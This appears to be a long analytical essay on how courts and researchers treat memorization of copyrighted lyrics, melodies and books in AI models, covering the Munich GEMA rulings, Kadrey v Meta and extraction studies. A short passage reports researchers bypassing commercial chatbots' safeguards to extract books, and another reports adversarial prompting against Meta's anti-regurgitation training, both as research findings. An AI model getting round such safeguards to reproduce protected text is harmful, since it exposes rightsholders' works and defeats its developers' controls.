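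The MP3 comparison also answers OpenAI's point about prompts. An MP3 file makes no sound until someone plays it, but the player does not compose the song. Likewise, before anyone enters a prompt, the weights already determine which probabilities it will produce. The comparison is less exact when it comes to output, because playing an MP3 file reliably yields the whole recording, while the models gave parts of some lyrics and made up others. The judges considered it enough that a model can recognizably reproduce the lyrics by generating likely token sequences.

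The court went further, saying that a reproduction exists even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to a model's parameters. That could cover text that the weights encode but the model almost never outputs, like many of the passages researchers measured in Llama 3.1 70B. No such text was in dispute in Munich, because the model had output the lyrics in response to simple questions.

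The LG München I held OpenAI responsible for the answers because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and because GEMA had not dictated any content in its questions. The court left open whether a user who provokes an output, as OpenAI did with its puzzle, might be responsible for it instead.

Taylor Wessing finds that the London and Munich rulings are "analytically comparable" and "part ways on proof". Getty's concession supports this, but the rulings also differ on learned patterns. The London judge treated them as the opposite of a stored copy, while the Munich judges considered that a sufficiently specific set of learned relationships can itself be a copy.

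### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

Text and data mining is automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. EU law allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the rightsholder has opted out. OpenAI argued that lawmakers had intended this exception to cover AI training, and that it must therefore cover any copies that training leaves in a model.

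The LG München I accepted that the text and data mining exception applies to AI training in principle, but not that it covers copies in the weights. The judges divided the process into three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and using it. The exception covers copies from the first phase because they make the analysis possible, while a copy that remains in the weights serves no further analysis. The judges added that the law gives authors no payment for mining because extracting mere information does not compete with their works. They found that a model that holds the lyrics interferes with the authors' ability to exploit them.

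OpenAI had called regurgitation a "rare bug" and said that it did not design its models to regenerate training data. This hurt its case, because the judges reasoned that unintended copies do not serve the purpose of mining. They also wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current techniques, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works. The outcome for developers therefore depends heavily on whether a court finds copies in the weights. Because this court found them, it did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out.

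### The appeal and Like Company v Google

Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. OpenAI told the trial court that it expected to wait about 18 months for an appeal hearing, which would put the hearing around May 2027. A German appeal court normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact as its starting point, but it re-examines them if there are specific reasons to doubt them. OpenAI could cite the short matches and the missing probabilities as such reasons, and the appeal court could appoint an expert, which the trial court did not do.

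GEMA asked the trial court, the LG München I, to suspend the case and refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court refused because it saw no doubt about the meaning of EU law. It also expected the EU court to address AI training in a pending Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). But GEMA had warned that the Hungarian court's questions described the technology imprecisely, and the European Copyright Society likewise called the reference "factually murky" and urged caution.

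Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on articles from these sites and reproducing the articles in Gemini's answers. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which does not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union. He advised the court to rule the two questions about training inadmissible, according to its press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). One of his reasons was that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the articles, whereas in Munich OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

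Its evidence from Gemini's answers would also reveal little about the weights. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it prepares an answer (retrieval-augmented generation), so matching words may come from a retrieved article. GEMA had ruled out this explanation by testing without web search.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) still discusses training in case the court wants to consider it. In Szpunar's view, training involves acts of reproduction, and he discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. He also sees no conflict between the text and data mining exception and the normal exploitation of works. He cautions that on such hypothetical matters he sometimes gives "a provisional view only". Because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the articles, he has no memorized text to assess, and his opinion cannot settle how a claimant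 should prove memorization.

The EU court heard the case on March 10, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists it as under deliberation since the opinion. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will leave the status of memorized text in a model for another case. The Munich appeal court could itself refer that question to the EU court. If the dispute reaches the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that court would generally have to refer the question unless the answer was already clear. Either court could refer it in a case about nine identified lyrics that both sides agree were in the training data.

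## GEMA v Suno in Munich: melodies

Less than nine months after the OpenAI ruling, the same chamber of the Munich court applied its approach to music. Suno, an American company, runs a service that turns a written request into a song with singing and accompaniment. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA sued it on January 21, 2025. In a 137-page judgment on July 31, 2026, LG München I (2026) found that two versions of Suno's model, 3.5 and 4, contain all six pop compositions in the case. The judges held that Suno had reproduced the works in Germany, where it kept the model on servers so that German users would get their songs quickly.

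GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not in the lyrics or the recordings. In the OpenAI case, the prompts contained none of the lyrics beyond the title, so matching words in the output suggested that the weights contained the lyrics. In the Suno case, GEMA entered the complete lyrics, so matching words are not evidence of memorization, and any such evidence has to come from the notes. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how far a song's words determine its tune.

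### The test

Suno's system combines a diffusion model with a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Suno trained it on millions of complete recordings and did not dispute that these included the six works. It paired the recordings with information such as title, genre and lyrics, so the model learned which sounds go with which words. Its software cut the audio into segments of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and turned each into a token describing features such as volume and timbre.

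Employees of GEMA and its lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style. They did not specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song, 338 times in all.

| Composition | Style entered | Identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
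| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Latino pop | 4 |

Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA would have received about 676. For each song, it filed the one it said showed the infringement most strikingly. It said the others infringed too but did not give them to the court.

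According to the judgment, GEMA's side entered the prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times in total. Nobody recorded which attempt produced the match or how many other recordings resembled the song, so the match rate could be anything from one recording in 352 upwards. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that producing the disputed version took 176 prompts, which is more specific than the facts in the judgment.

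The version of "Atemlos" that GEMA filed is close to the original. It has the same key and tempo, the same four sections, an identical rhythm in the verse and a nearly identical melody in the chorus. It lacks the introduction and the short ending, and it changes some notes and chords. The match for "Daddy Cool" is looser. The judges heard the same musical question in the verse and the same answer in the chorus. But the generated version simplifies the bass line and changes two of the chords, and its string parts only roughly match the original.

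### Why the words do not supply the tune

Suno argued that lyrics determine much of the music, because the number of syllables and the pattern of stresses dictate the rhythm and the contour of the melody. According to Suno, GEMA had narrowed the possible melodies so far by supplying the lyrics that the model could generate the rest from general musical patterns.

LG München I accepted a small part of this. A composer normally puts a stressed syllable on a stressed beat, and the number of syllables can affect the length of the notes. But the words do not determine the pitch of each note, the size of the melody's leaps, the chords or the tempo. Composers can set the same text to completely different tunes, as Schubert and Carl Loewe did with Goethe's poem "Erlkönig". A label like "Schlager" or "disco" also fits many different tunes. The judges concluded that the prompts had not determined the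 melodies, which must therefore have come from the model.

This reasoning is persuasive for pitch and harmony but weaker for rhythm. The identical rhythm in the verse of "Atemlos" may come partly from the lyrics. The shared key is harder to explain by the lyrics, since nothing in the prompt called for B major.

The judges also drew on a study of Suno's model. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh et al., 2025) replaced lyrics with nonsense that kept the sound, rhyme and cadence of the original, as its title does with Eminem's "mom's spaghetti". The model often responded with music very close to the original song. The meaning of the words therefore cannot explain the match. Suno could argue that their sound does, because sound shapes a melody, but a pattern of syllables contains no pitches. The experiment fits better with a model that uses the sound of the lyrics to retrieve a tune it has learned. It also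 suggests a weakness in Suno's filter against protected lyrics, which Suno says blocks them when a user enters them word for word.

### Repeating a prompt and steering the model

Suno accused GEMA of provoking the matches with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The judges called this simply wrong. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six works.

They then distinguished repetition from steering. When someone enters the same prompt again in an independent run, the input and weights don't change, so neither do the probabilities from which the system draws its output. A steering prompt changes those probabilities by adding suggestive instructions. OpenAI's puzzle in the earlier case, with a clue to every word of the lyrics, was an extreme form of steering. Suno had also described GEMA's prompts as "iteratively refined", which does not fit 176 identical prompts.

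The distinction is correct for each single attempt, but it leaves out the effect of making many. If every recording has a probability p of matching by coincidence, the probability of at least one match in n recordings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of a coincidental match is one in 1,000 per recording, a match in a single recording would be fairly good evidence. Generating more recordings doesn't put a melody into the model, but over 352 recordings it raises the probability of at least one coincidental match to about 30 percent. For the same reason, the other 3,441 prompts deserved more attention than the court gave them. If GEMA tried many songs and sued over those with the best matches, each match is somewhat weaker evidence. However, GEMA also filed outputs for further songs that it said infringed, which suggests that the matches were more than a few coincidences.

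Suno also objected that GEMA had filed only one output per work. LG München I replied that memorization does not require the same output every time. The networks themselves are deterministic, and in the transformer chance plays a role only when a token is selected. A melody can therefore be in the weights even if most outputs do not reproduce it.

That explains why a memorized song may appear only occasionally, but it doesn't show that the model memorized the song, because a model that had memorized nothing would be just as deterministic. One output is enough to show memorization only if it is too close to the original for a model that hadn't memorized the song to have produced it in the same number of attempts.

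### What one match in 176 prompts proves

The judges ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex and the matches extensive. They added that Suno had not blamed coincidence. Their wording is careless in one place, because they also rule out chance as the reason "the lyrics" were reproduced, when GEMA had supplied the lyrics. A rough calculation shows that their conclusion is still sound for most of the songs.

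Suppose the lyrics and style narrow each note of a melody to two equally likely pitches. This assumption favors Suno, because a singer normally has more than two notes to choose from. A model choosing at random would then get 30 consecutive notes right about once in a billion attempts (2³⁰), and the chance of this happening at least once in 352 recordings would be about one in three million.

But the court did not require every note to match. If up to five of the 30 notes may differ, the chance of at least one match in 352 recordings rises to about one in 18, so a match is poor evidence. With 60 notes and up to ten differences, the chance falls to about one in 35,000. The strength of an approximate match depends heavily on its length and on how many differences the court allows. Nobody stated a limit in this case, and nobody measured how closely the model's tunes resemble songs outside its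 training data, as a test with a matched control would do.

The match for "Atemlos" runs through a verse, a pre-chorus, a chorus and a section after it, so coincidence is not a serious explanation even after 176 prompts. The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" mostly repeats one two-bar motif with two variations. Once a model has produced the motif, the repetitions add little evidence against coincidence. But GEMA entered the prompt for this song only four times, so there were few opportunities for a chance match.

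LG München I treated the figure of 176 prompts very differently when it turned from what the model stores to what users can get. It rejected GEMA's claim that Suno was making the works available to the public. That right applies only if people can access a work at a time of their own choosing, and the judges reasoned that users who may need up to 176 identical prompts do not choose when they get the song.

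Both answers can be right, because the weights may encode a melody that the system seldom produces. Suno's free service allows ten songs a day, or five prompts if both recordings from each prompt count. At one chance in 176 per prompt, a user would wait about 35 days, on average, for "Atemlos". At one chance in four, the user would usually get the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" on the first day. The judges nevertheless rejected the claim for all six works, because GEMA had to prove regular access and had filed only its most striking results. These made its case on storage vivid, but the recordings it kept back were its best evidence on access and might have shown that access was regular.

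The loss did little harm to GEMA's case because the court held that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public. PPC Land reports that the court regarded providing the model as itself an act of communication.

### Three refusals of expert evidence

Suno asked LG München I to appoint experts on whether the compositions were original enough for copyright, whether the model had memorized them, and whether the outputs resembled them. The court refused all three requests.

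German law judges originality from the viewpoint of people reasonably familiar with music, and the judges counted themselves among them. They had listened to the songs in court and read reports by experts each side had hired. According to the judgment, Suno's own expert found at least some original elements in every composition except "Rasputin", so the judges' decision to assess originality themselves probably made little difference.

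The refusal on memorization is more important. The judges dealt separately with each thing Suno wanted to prove. Whether weights amount to a reproduction is a question of law, on which a technical expert cannot testify. Suno also wanted to prove that its model does not work like a large database, but the judges had never assumed that it did. As for Suno's claim that outputs cannot prove memorization, the judges found that Suno had neither engaged sufficiently with the studies GEMA had filed nor described a plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. They found that its privately commissioned technical report did not make up for this.

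Suno's own explanation did not help its case. Suno said that training data can contain several versions of the same work, so a model learns strong links between rare descriptions, such as a particular set of lyrics, and the work's key, rhythm and other properties. The judges cited this passage when discussing what causes memorization. They did so with good reason, because the lyrics of "Rasputin" belong to one song, and a model that strongly links those words to their notes has learned the melody.

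Still, an expert could have determined how closely Suno's model would match "Daddy Cool" if it had not been trained on the song. Studies of other models, or even of Suno's, establish that memorization happens but don't answer that question. German courts may not reject relevant evidence merely because they are already convinced of the opposite. The judges avoided that objection by finding that Suno had not sufficiently supported its request for an expert, and a higher court could disagree.

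The third refusal concerned similarity. The legal test is whether an average listener recognizes original elements of the composition, and the judges said they were average listeners themselves. They also compared written scores, relying mainly on a report from GEMA's side. Suno disputed only parts of the report's transcription.

For a legal finding of infringement, this is a reasonable way to proceed. But the court then also used recognizability as proof of memorization, for which it is weaker evidence because the generated songs contain the original lyrics, which GEMA typed in. Anyone who hears the lyrics of "Atemlos" sung over a Schlager beat will think of "Atemlos", whatever the tune. The written scores reduce this problem because they allow a note-by-note comparison. Roh and colleagues combined human ratings with software that scored melody, rhythm and harmony separately. A court-appointed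 expert could have done the same, or played the judges the melodies without the words.

### MP3 files, JPEGs and the missing "parameter player"

As in the OpenAI case, the judges held that weights can contain a copy in the form of probability values, and they repeated their comparisons with MP3 and JPEG files. The MP3 comparison is more apt here than it was for lyrics, because Suno's audio tokens, like MP3 compression, discard fine detail. Suno argued that this loss makes exact reconstruction of a recording impossible. The judges replied that a copy need not be exact. They explained that they call memorization "complete" when the weights have taken over some of a work's content as well as general patterns, even if they don't hold the whole work.

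Suno's main objection was that no "parameter player" exists that would let an ordinary person hear what is in its model's weights, as a music player does with an MP3 file. It argued that a copy requires a stable, addressable stored state from which anyone can reproduce the work repeatedly, regardless of context. It relied on *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 decision in which the EU's top court denied copyright protection to the taste of a cheese because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively.

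The judges answered that the cheese decision concerns what can be a protected work, and that music clearly can be. In their view, Suno's generator acts as a player, since ordinary users can hear the songs by entering simple prompts. They held that, in any case, the law does not require repeatable playback. They added that someone with full access to the parameters could reach the stored state repeatedly and independently of context.

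That last statement goes further than the evidence. Someone who controlled the random draws could make the system produce the same song every time, but the result would still depend on context, because the song appears in response to the lyrics. The comparison with files also leaves out a difference. All the data in an MP3 file serve one recording, while a model uses the same weights for every song it generates. The comparison doesn't help to decide whether a particular melody is in the weights either, because everyone already knows that an MP3 file contains its song.

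### The capacity argument

Suno also argued that its parameters did not have enough room to store even 1 percent of the training data, and asked why any small part the model did hold would include these six songs. Professor Brox had made a similar calculation about Stable Diffusion in London. LG München I dismissed the point as irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything, and held that GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorized these works. The judges gave no figures, but published measurements support their view.

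*How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by John X. Morris and colleagues, estimates how much information a network can hold. The researchers trained small language models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Because random strings have no patterns to learn, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers calculated how many bits each model saved in describing the strings, and added more strings until the total stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

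The estimate gives a simple rule:

capacity in bits ≈ 3.6 × number of parameters

If the rule also holds for much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, would have a capacity of about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token and two bits per character when well compressed, that text takes up about 120 trillion bits. The model would therefore have room for about 0.2 percent of its training data, well below the 1 percent in Suno's argument. That capacity would still hold about 210,000 novels of 100,000 words, since each has around 600,000 characters and compresses to about 1.2 million bits.

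The judgment does not give the size of Suno's model. If it has a billion parameters and the estimate for language models carries over to music, its capacity would be 3.6 billion bits. A song of three and a half minutes takes about 27 million bits as an ordinary MP3 file, so the model would have room for about 130 recordings out of millions. GEMA, however, claimed only compositions, which need far less space. A vocal melody of 400 notes, at ten bits per note for pitch and length, takes 4,000 bits. Six such melodies would use less than 0.001 percent of the capacity. Even if chords and arrangement needed a hundred times as much, the total would remain below 0.1 percent.

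These figures are upper limits because real training data contain patterns, and a model uses much of its capacity to learn them. Morris and colleagues found that once a collection of text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes less of each example and generalizes more. If Llama 3.1 70B divided its capacity evenly among its training tokens, each novel would get about 2,500 bits, enough for some 1,260 characters, or less than a page.

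But models memorize material much more readily when it recurs in the training data, and Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the real text they used. Recurrence is an answer to Suno's question about the six songs. All of them are famous hits of the kind that people upload in many versions to YouTube, where Suno got its copies. GEMA also chose which songs to sue over after testing the model. The capacity argument proves that Suno's model cannot have memorized most of its training data, but the model could still have memorized "Forever Young".

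### American law and the next appeal

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the Munich judges also applied American copyright law to the training, including the doctrine of fair use. They rejected Suno's defense, partly because the model generates copies that compete with the originals. Musicologize's *The GEMA v Suno verdict dropped today* observes that this reasoning depends on the premise that the model memorized the originals. As in the OpenAI case, the judges also relied on memorization to reject the German exception for text and data mining. Their second reason was that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading and so never had lawful access to the recordings.

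The judges used the number 176 again when they discussed market harm, this time in GEMA's favor. According to PPC Land, they noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 and considered the effect on the market significant even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a substantially similar song. This reasoning treats GEMA's test as a sample of ordinary use. But those rates are for people who paste in the complete lyrics of a famous song, and the two sides disagreed about whether users commonly do that. Logs of real prompts would have been better evidence of ordinary use.

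The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany and offering such models there. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. Suno said after the hearing that it no longer kept any model weights on German servers. The judges disregarded the statement because it came too late, and because only a binding promise backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition.

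Suno said on the day of the ruling that it disagreed and would consider an appeal, according to Musicologize. In a summary available in September 2026, the law firm CMS described the judgment as not yet final. An appeal court would have to consider how the Munich judges distinguished two American rulings from 2025, in which Anthropic and Meta had successfully argued that training on books was fair use. The Munich judges wrote that nobody in those cases had identified outputs that recognizably reproduced the works.

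## Kadrey v Meta and the experiments on extracting books

In one of those two American cases, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their work. Experts for both sides tried to make the models reproduce the plaintiffs' books. On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Meta summary judgment on fair use, writing that Llama is "not capable of generating enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter".

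A month earlier, a group of researchers had reported that one Llama model had memorized some books almost entirely. Both findings can be right. The experts in the lawsuit tested what Llama would output, while the researchers measured the probabilities its weights assign to a book's text, and these two kinds of test can give very different results for the same book.

### The fifty-token limit

Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from outputting certain texts, including copyrighted ones. Its expert tested this training with adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model regurgitate its training data. No model produced more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model most prone to regurgitation to produce 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of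 the books. Judge Chhabria did not name either expert or specify which versions of Llama they tested or how they chose the passages.

A passage of 50 tokens is about 35 or 40 English words, which is still more than twice as long as the passage from "Männer" that was enough for the Munich court.

The limit of 50 may come from the tests and not from the models. Researchers commonly check whether a model can produce the next 50 tokens of a text, and such a test cannot detect a longer match. The plaintiffs' expert reported how often she got 50 tokens, which suggests that she was looking for that length. If she had drawn the passages at random from the books, her figure of 60 percent would mean that the model could reproduce most of their text, which her own testimony rules out. She may have chosen passages that the model was likely to reproduce.

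### What the court used the tests for

Judge Chhabria did not decide whether Llama's weights contain copies of the books. Meta accepted that it had copied the books for training, so the plaintiffs did not need evidence from the weights to prove copying. The tests mattered mainly for one of the four fair use factors, the effect on the market for the original work. If Llama could generate large parts of a book, people might read its output instead of buying the book.

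The judge cited an appeals court ruling that Google Books did no significant harm to authors, although the search service showed users scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book. Llama offered much less text. He also relied on the tests to reject the authors' argument that Llama merely repackages their books. Both points concern what users can get from the model, so tests of its output are suitable evidence. The judge found more promise in the argument that AI-generated books would flood the market, but the authors had offered almost no evidence for it. His ruling applies only to the thirteen plaintiffs, and it left open their separate claim that Meta had distributed their books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

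Two days earlier, another judge of the same court had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) that training the Claude models on books was fair use. The law firm Finnegan notes that the authors who sued challenged only the training, not any output users received. According to Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025), the record contained no infringing outputs, and their absence was central to the decision. That absence resulted from how the authors framed their case, not from an experiment, so it is not evidence that Claude had memorized nothing.

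### Measuring a whole book without sampling

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found extensive memorization. The current version covers 14 models and 200 books, all from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by the Kadrey plaintiffs. Mark Lemley, who helped lead the legal analysis, has represented AI companies in copyright litigation.

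They tested each book in four steps.

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the book. The first 50 are the prefix, which serves as the prompt, and the other 50 are the true continuation.
2. Calculate the generation probability of the true continuation from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any output.
3. Count the continuation as extracted if the result is at least 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 attempts.
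4. Move ten characters further into the book and repeat, until the end.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so this gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. The steps must be small because nobody outside the developer knows where the training software divided the text, and a model may continue a sentence correctly from one starting point but not from another.

The probabilities are for top-k sampling, which draws each token from the 40 most probable. If any token of the true continuation is not among those 40, the continuation has a probability of zero. A 50-token continuation reaches the threshold of 0.1 percent only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.87 or higher.

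The researchers summarize the result for a book as its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation ÷ all characters in the book

At roughly four characters per token, each character falls inside about 20 overlapping continuations, and it counts as covered if the model succeeds on any one of them. The models came nowhere near the threshold on original text from books published after their training, so this overlap does not make chance matches look like memorization. But each passage starts with 50 tokens of the real book, so a coverage of 80 percent means that the model could supply most of the book in short pieces to someone who already had the text.

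### Which books the models had memorized

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, as far as this method could detect. The exceptions were mostly famous books, and the results varied greatly between models. The table shows coverage for eight books in four models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
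|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 2.6% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67.3% | 16.2% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 0.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 2.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Coates) | 8.4% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 4.4% |
| *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* (Díaz) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
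| *The Bedwetter* (Silverman) | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* (Kadrey) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Meta trained all three of the Llama models on Books3, but the coverage of *Ulysses* rises from 1.6 percent in Llama 1 65B to 76.1 percent in the slightly larger Llama 3.1 70B. Meta had added books from LibGen, another pirate library, to the newer model's training data, which may have given it more copies of the same text. Memorization also varies with model size. Llama 3.1 8B belongs to the same family as the 70B model but has memorized very little of *Harry Potter*. A court can therefore learn little from a test of "Llama" unless the expert specifies the exact model. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has memorized more than half of *Harry Potter*, but Alibaba has not disclosed whether it used Books3.

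An average over the whole collection hides these differences. When Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from Books3 on Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6 percent passed the threshold. A defendant could accurately cite that figure to show that memorization is rare, even though the model has memorized nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Copyright claims concern particular works, so the relevant figure is the one for the work at issue.

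Coverage also depends on the probability threshold. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, it is 90.9 percent if each continuation must have a probability of at least 1 percent, and 43.3 percent if the minimum is 50 percent. Even at this strictest setting, the model would produce that 43.3 percent of the book, in pieces, within about two attempts per piece.

The researchers then tried to recover the whole of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of its first chapter. They gave these words to Llama 3.1 70B and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. They chose the tokens by beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. They otherwise intervened only to insert a plain chapter number wherever the model would have ended the text after a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a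 similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call it an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### A plaintiff's book in Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 70B has largely memorized a book by the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* (2025) lists among the Kadrey plaintiffs. With 50-token prefixes, the coverage of his *We Were Eight Years in Power* is 14.3 percent. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefixes to up to 800 tokens, they found that the model had memorized most of the book, although some long stretches never passed the threshold.

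Famous quotations probably account for little of the result. The book quotes the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which a model could have memorized from other sources. But Phi 4, a smaller model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, also reproduces these quotations, and its coverage of the book is only 0.7 percent.

Coates's other books gave very different results. Coverage of *The Water Dancer* in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.9 percent, and none of the 14 models passed the threshold anywhere in *The Beautiful Struggle*. Almost none of Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* could be extracted, even with long prefixes. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because each book needs its own test. Such tests are practical, at least for open-weight models. Testing *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Llama 3.1 70B with four graphics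 processors took about an hour and a half using 50-token prefixes and about 13 hours using 800-token prefixes.

The result for Coates's book contradicts the testimony about "any significant percentage" if that testimony referred to what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized. It is much weaker evidence against Judge Chhabria's finding on market harm, because a reader would need the book itself to supply the prefixes, and the researchers write that nobody would realistically extract a whole book that way. The first version of their paper appeared in May 2025, the month the judge heard arguments, but he did not cite it.

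### Why the two sets of tests differ

The two sets of tests largely agree for most of the plaintiffs' books in the study. For example, either method would yield almost nothing for *Sandman Slim*. The tests conflict mainly over books like Coates's, and several differences in how they work could explain this.

The researchers tested models that continue a text, before any training as chatbots, while Meta's expert tested models that Meta had trained not to output protected text. That extra training can make a model refuse or change the subject while leaving much of what it memorized in the weights, so testing the model afterward can miss memorization.

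The amount of text extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The weights are the same in both tests, so the shorter prompts did not extract about two thirds of the book, which the model could continue correctly when given more context. Long prompts do not make every text appear memorized, since many passages from the training data stayed below the threshold at every length, as did the original text of a novel published after the model's training.

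An expert who reads probabilities can also find passages that an expert who reads outputs would miss. Suppose a continuation has a probability of 0.1 percent, just enough to count as extracted in the study. An expert who samples 20 outputs has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it, and would need nearly 3,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance. An expert who reads the token probabilities can find it in one calculation. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, both sides' experts could have done this, but Judge Chhabria described only the text the models generated.

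Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can miss memorized text no matter how often an expert repeats the prompt. Suppose the first token of a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.01 and the other 49 have 0.99 each. The whole continuation then has a probability of about 0.6 percent. Sampling would produce it about once in 160 attempts, but greedy decoding never would, because it always chooses a more probable first token. That wrong token may be something trivial, such as a line break where the book has a space.

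### Extracting books from commercial chat models

Outsiders cannot download the weights of most commercial models, so they usually have to rely on the models' outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to recover books from four such models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Companies have since replaced all four with newer models. The amount of text the researchers recovered varied by model and book, and some attempts failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book's opening when simply asked to, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

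These results undermine any general claim that commercial safeguards make extraction impossible. They are poor evidence of what ordinary users receive, because for each model the researchers chose the settings that yielded the most text. For the same reason, the amounts recovered do not show which of the four models has memorized the most. A model that produces little may have memorized little, or its safeguards may have worked better against this method.

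Failed extractions are therefore even harder to interpret for a commercial model than for an open-weight one. If a chatbot refuses to continue a novel, an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the cause is the model's training, a filter in the surrounding software, the wording of the prompt, or the absence of the novel from the weights.

### How much a failed extraction proves

Although a failed extraction does not show that the weights lack a text, it can make memorization less likely. How much less depends on how well the test would have detected the text if the model had memorized it. Suppose that a test detects memorized text with probability s and never wrongly reports text that the model has not memorized. After a failed test,

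odds of memorization = odds before the test × (1 − s)

The 20 attempts in the example above have an s of about 0.02, so their failure barely changes the odds. With 3,000 attempts, s is about 0.95, and a failure cuts the odds to a twentieth of their previous value. But this applies only to a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1 percent, given that prompt and selection rule. If the text is less probable or needs a longer prompt, 3,000 attempts may have little chance of finding it.

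An expert can estimate s by running the same test on text that the model is known to have memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* is an obvious choice. If the expert's prompts cannot recover even that book, their failure to recover a plaintiff's novel means very little. Recovering *Harry Potter* would be only a minimum requirement, since the model has memorized it unusually well. A better check would include passages memorized less strongly, such as those in *Beloved* that the model reproduces only when given long prefixes. Judge Chhabria's opinion mentions no such check.

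A failed extraction is even weaker evidence that a developer did not train on a book. Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from Books3, all of which were in Llama's training data, and more than 99 percent of them failed the extraction test on Llama 3.1 70B.

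## Tests that compare training text with text the model never saw

A test can also err in the opposite direction, by reporting that a model has memorized a text that is merely easy to predict. A capable model will correctly continue a list of Roman numerals or a stock legal phrase even if the document was not in its training data. The Munich judges addressed this concern by pointing to the length and complexity of the songs. Researchers prefer to measure the false-positive rate, which is how often a test reports memorization of material the model was not trained on. They disagree about whether an outsider can measure that rate for a commercial model.

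### Membership inference as proof

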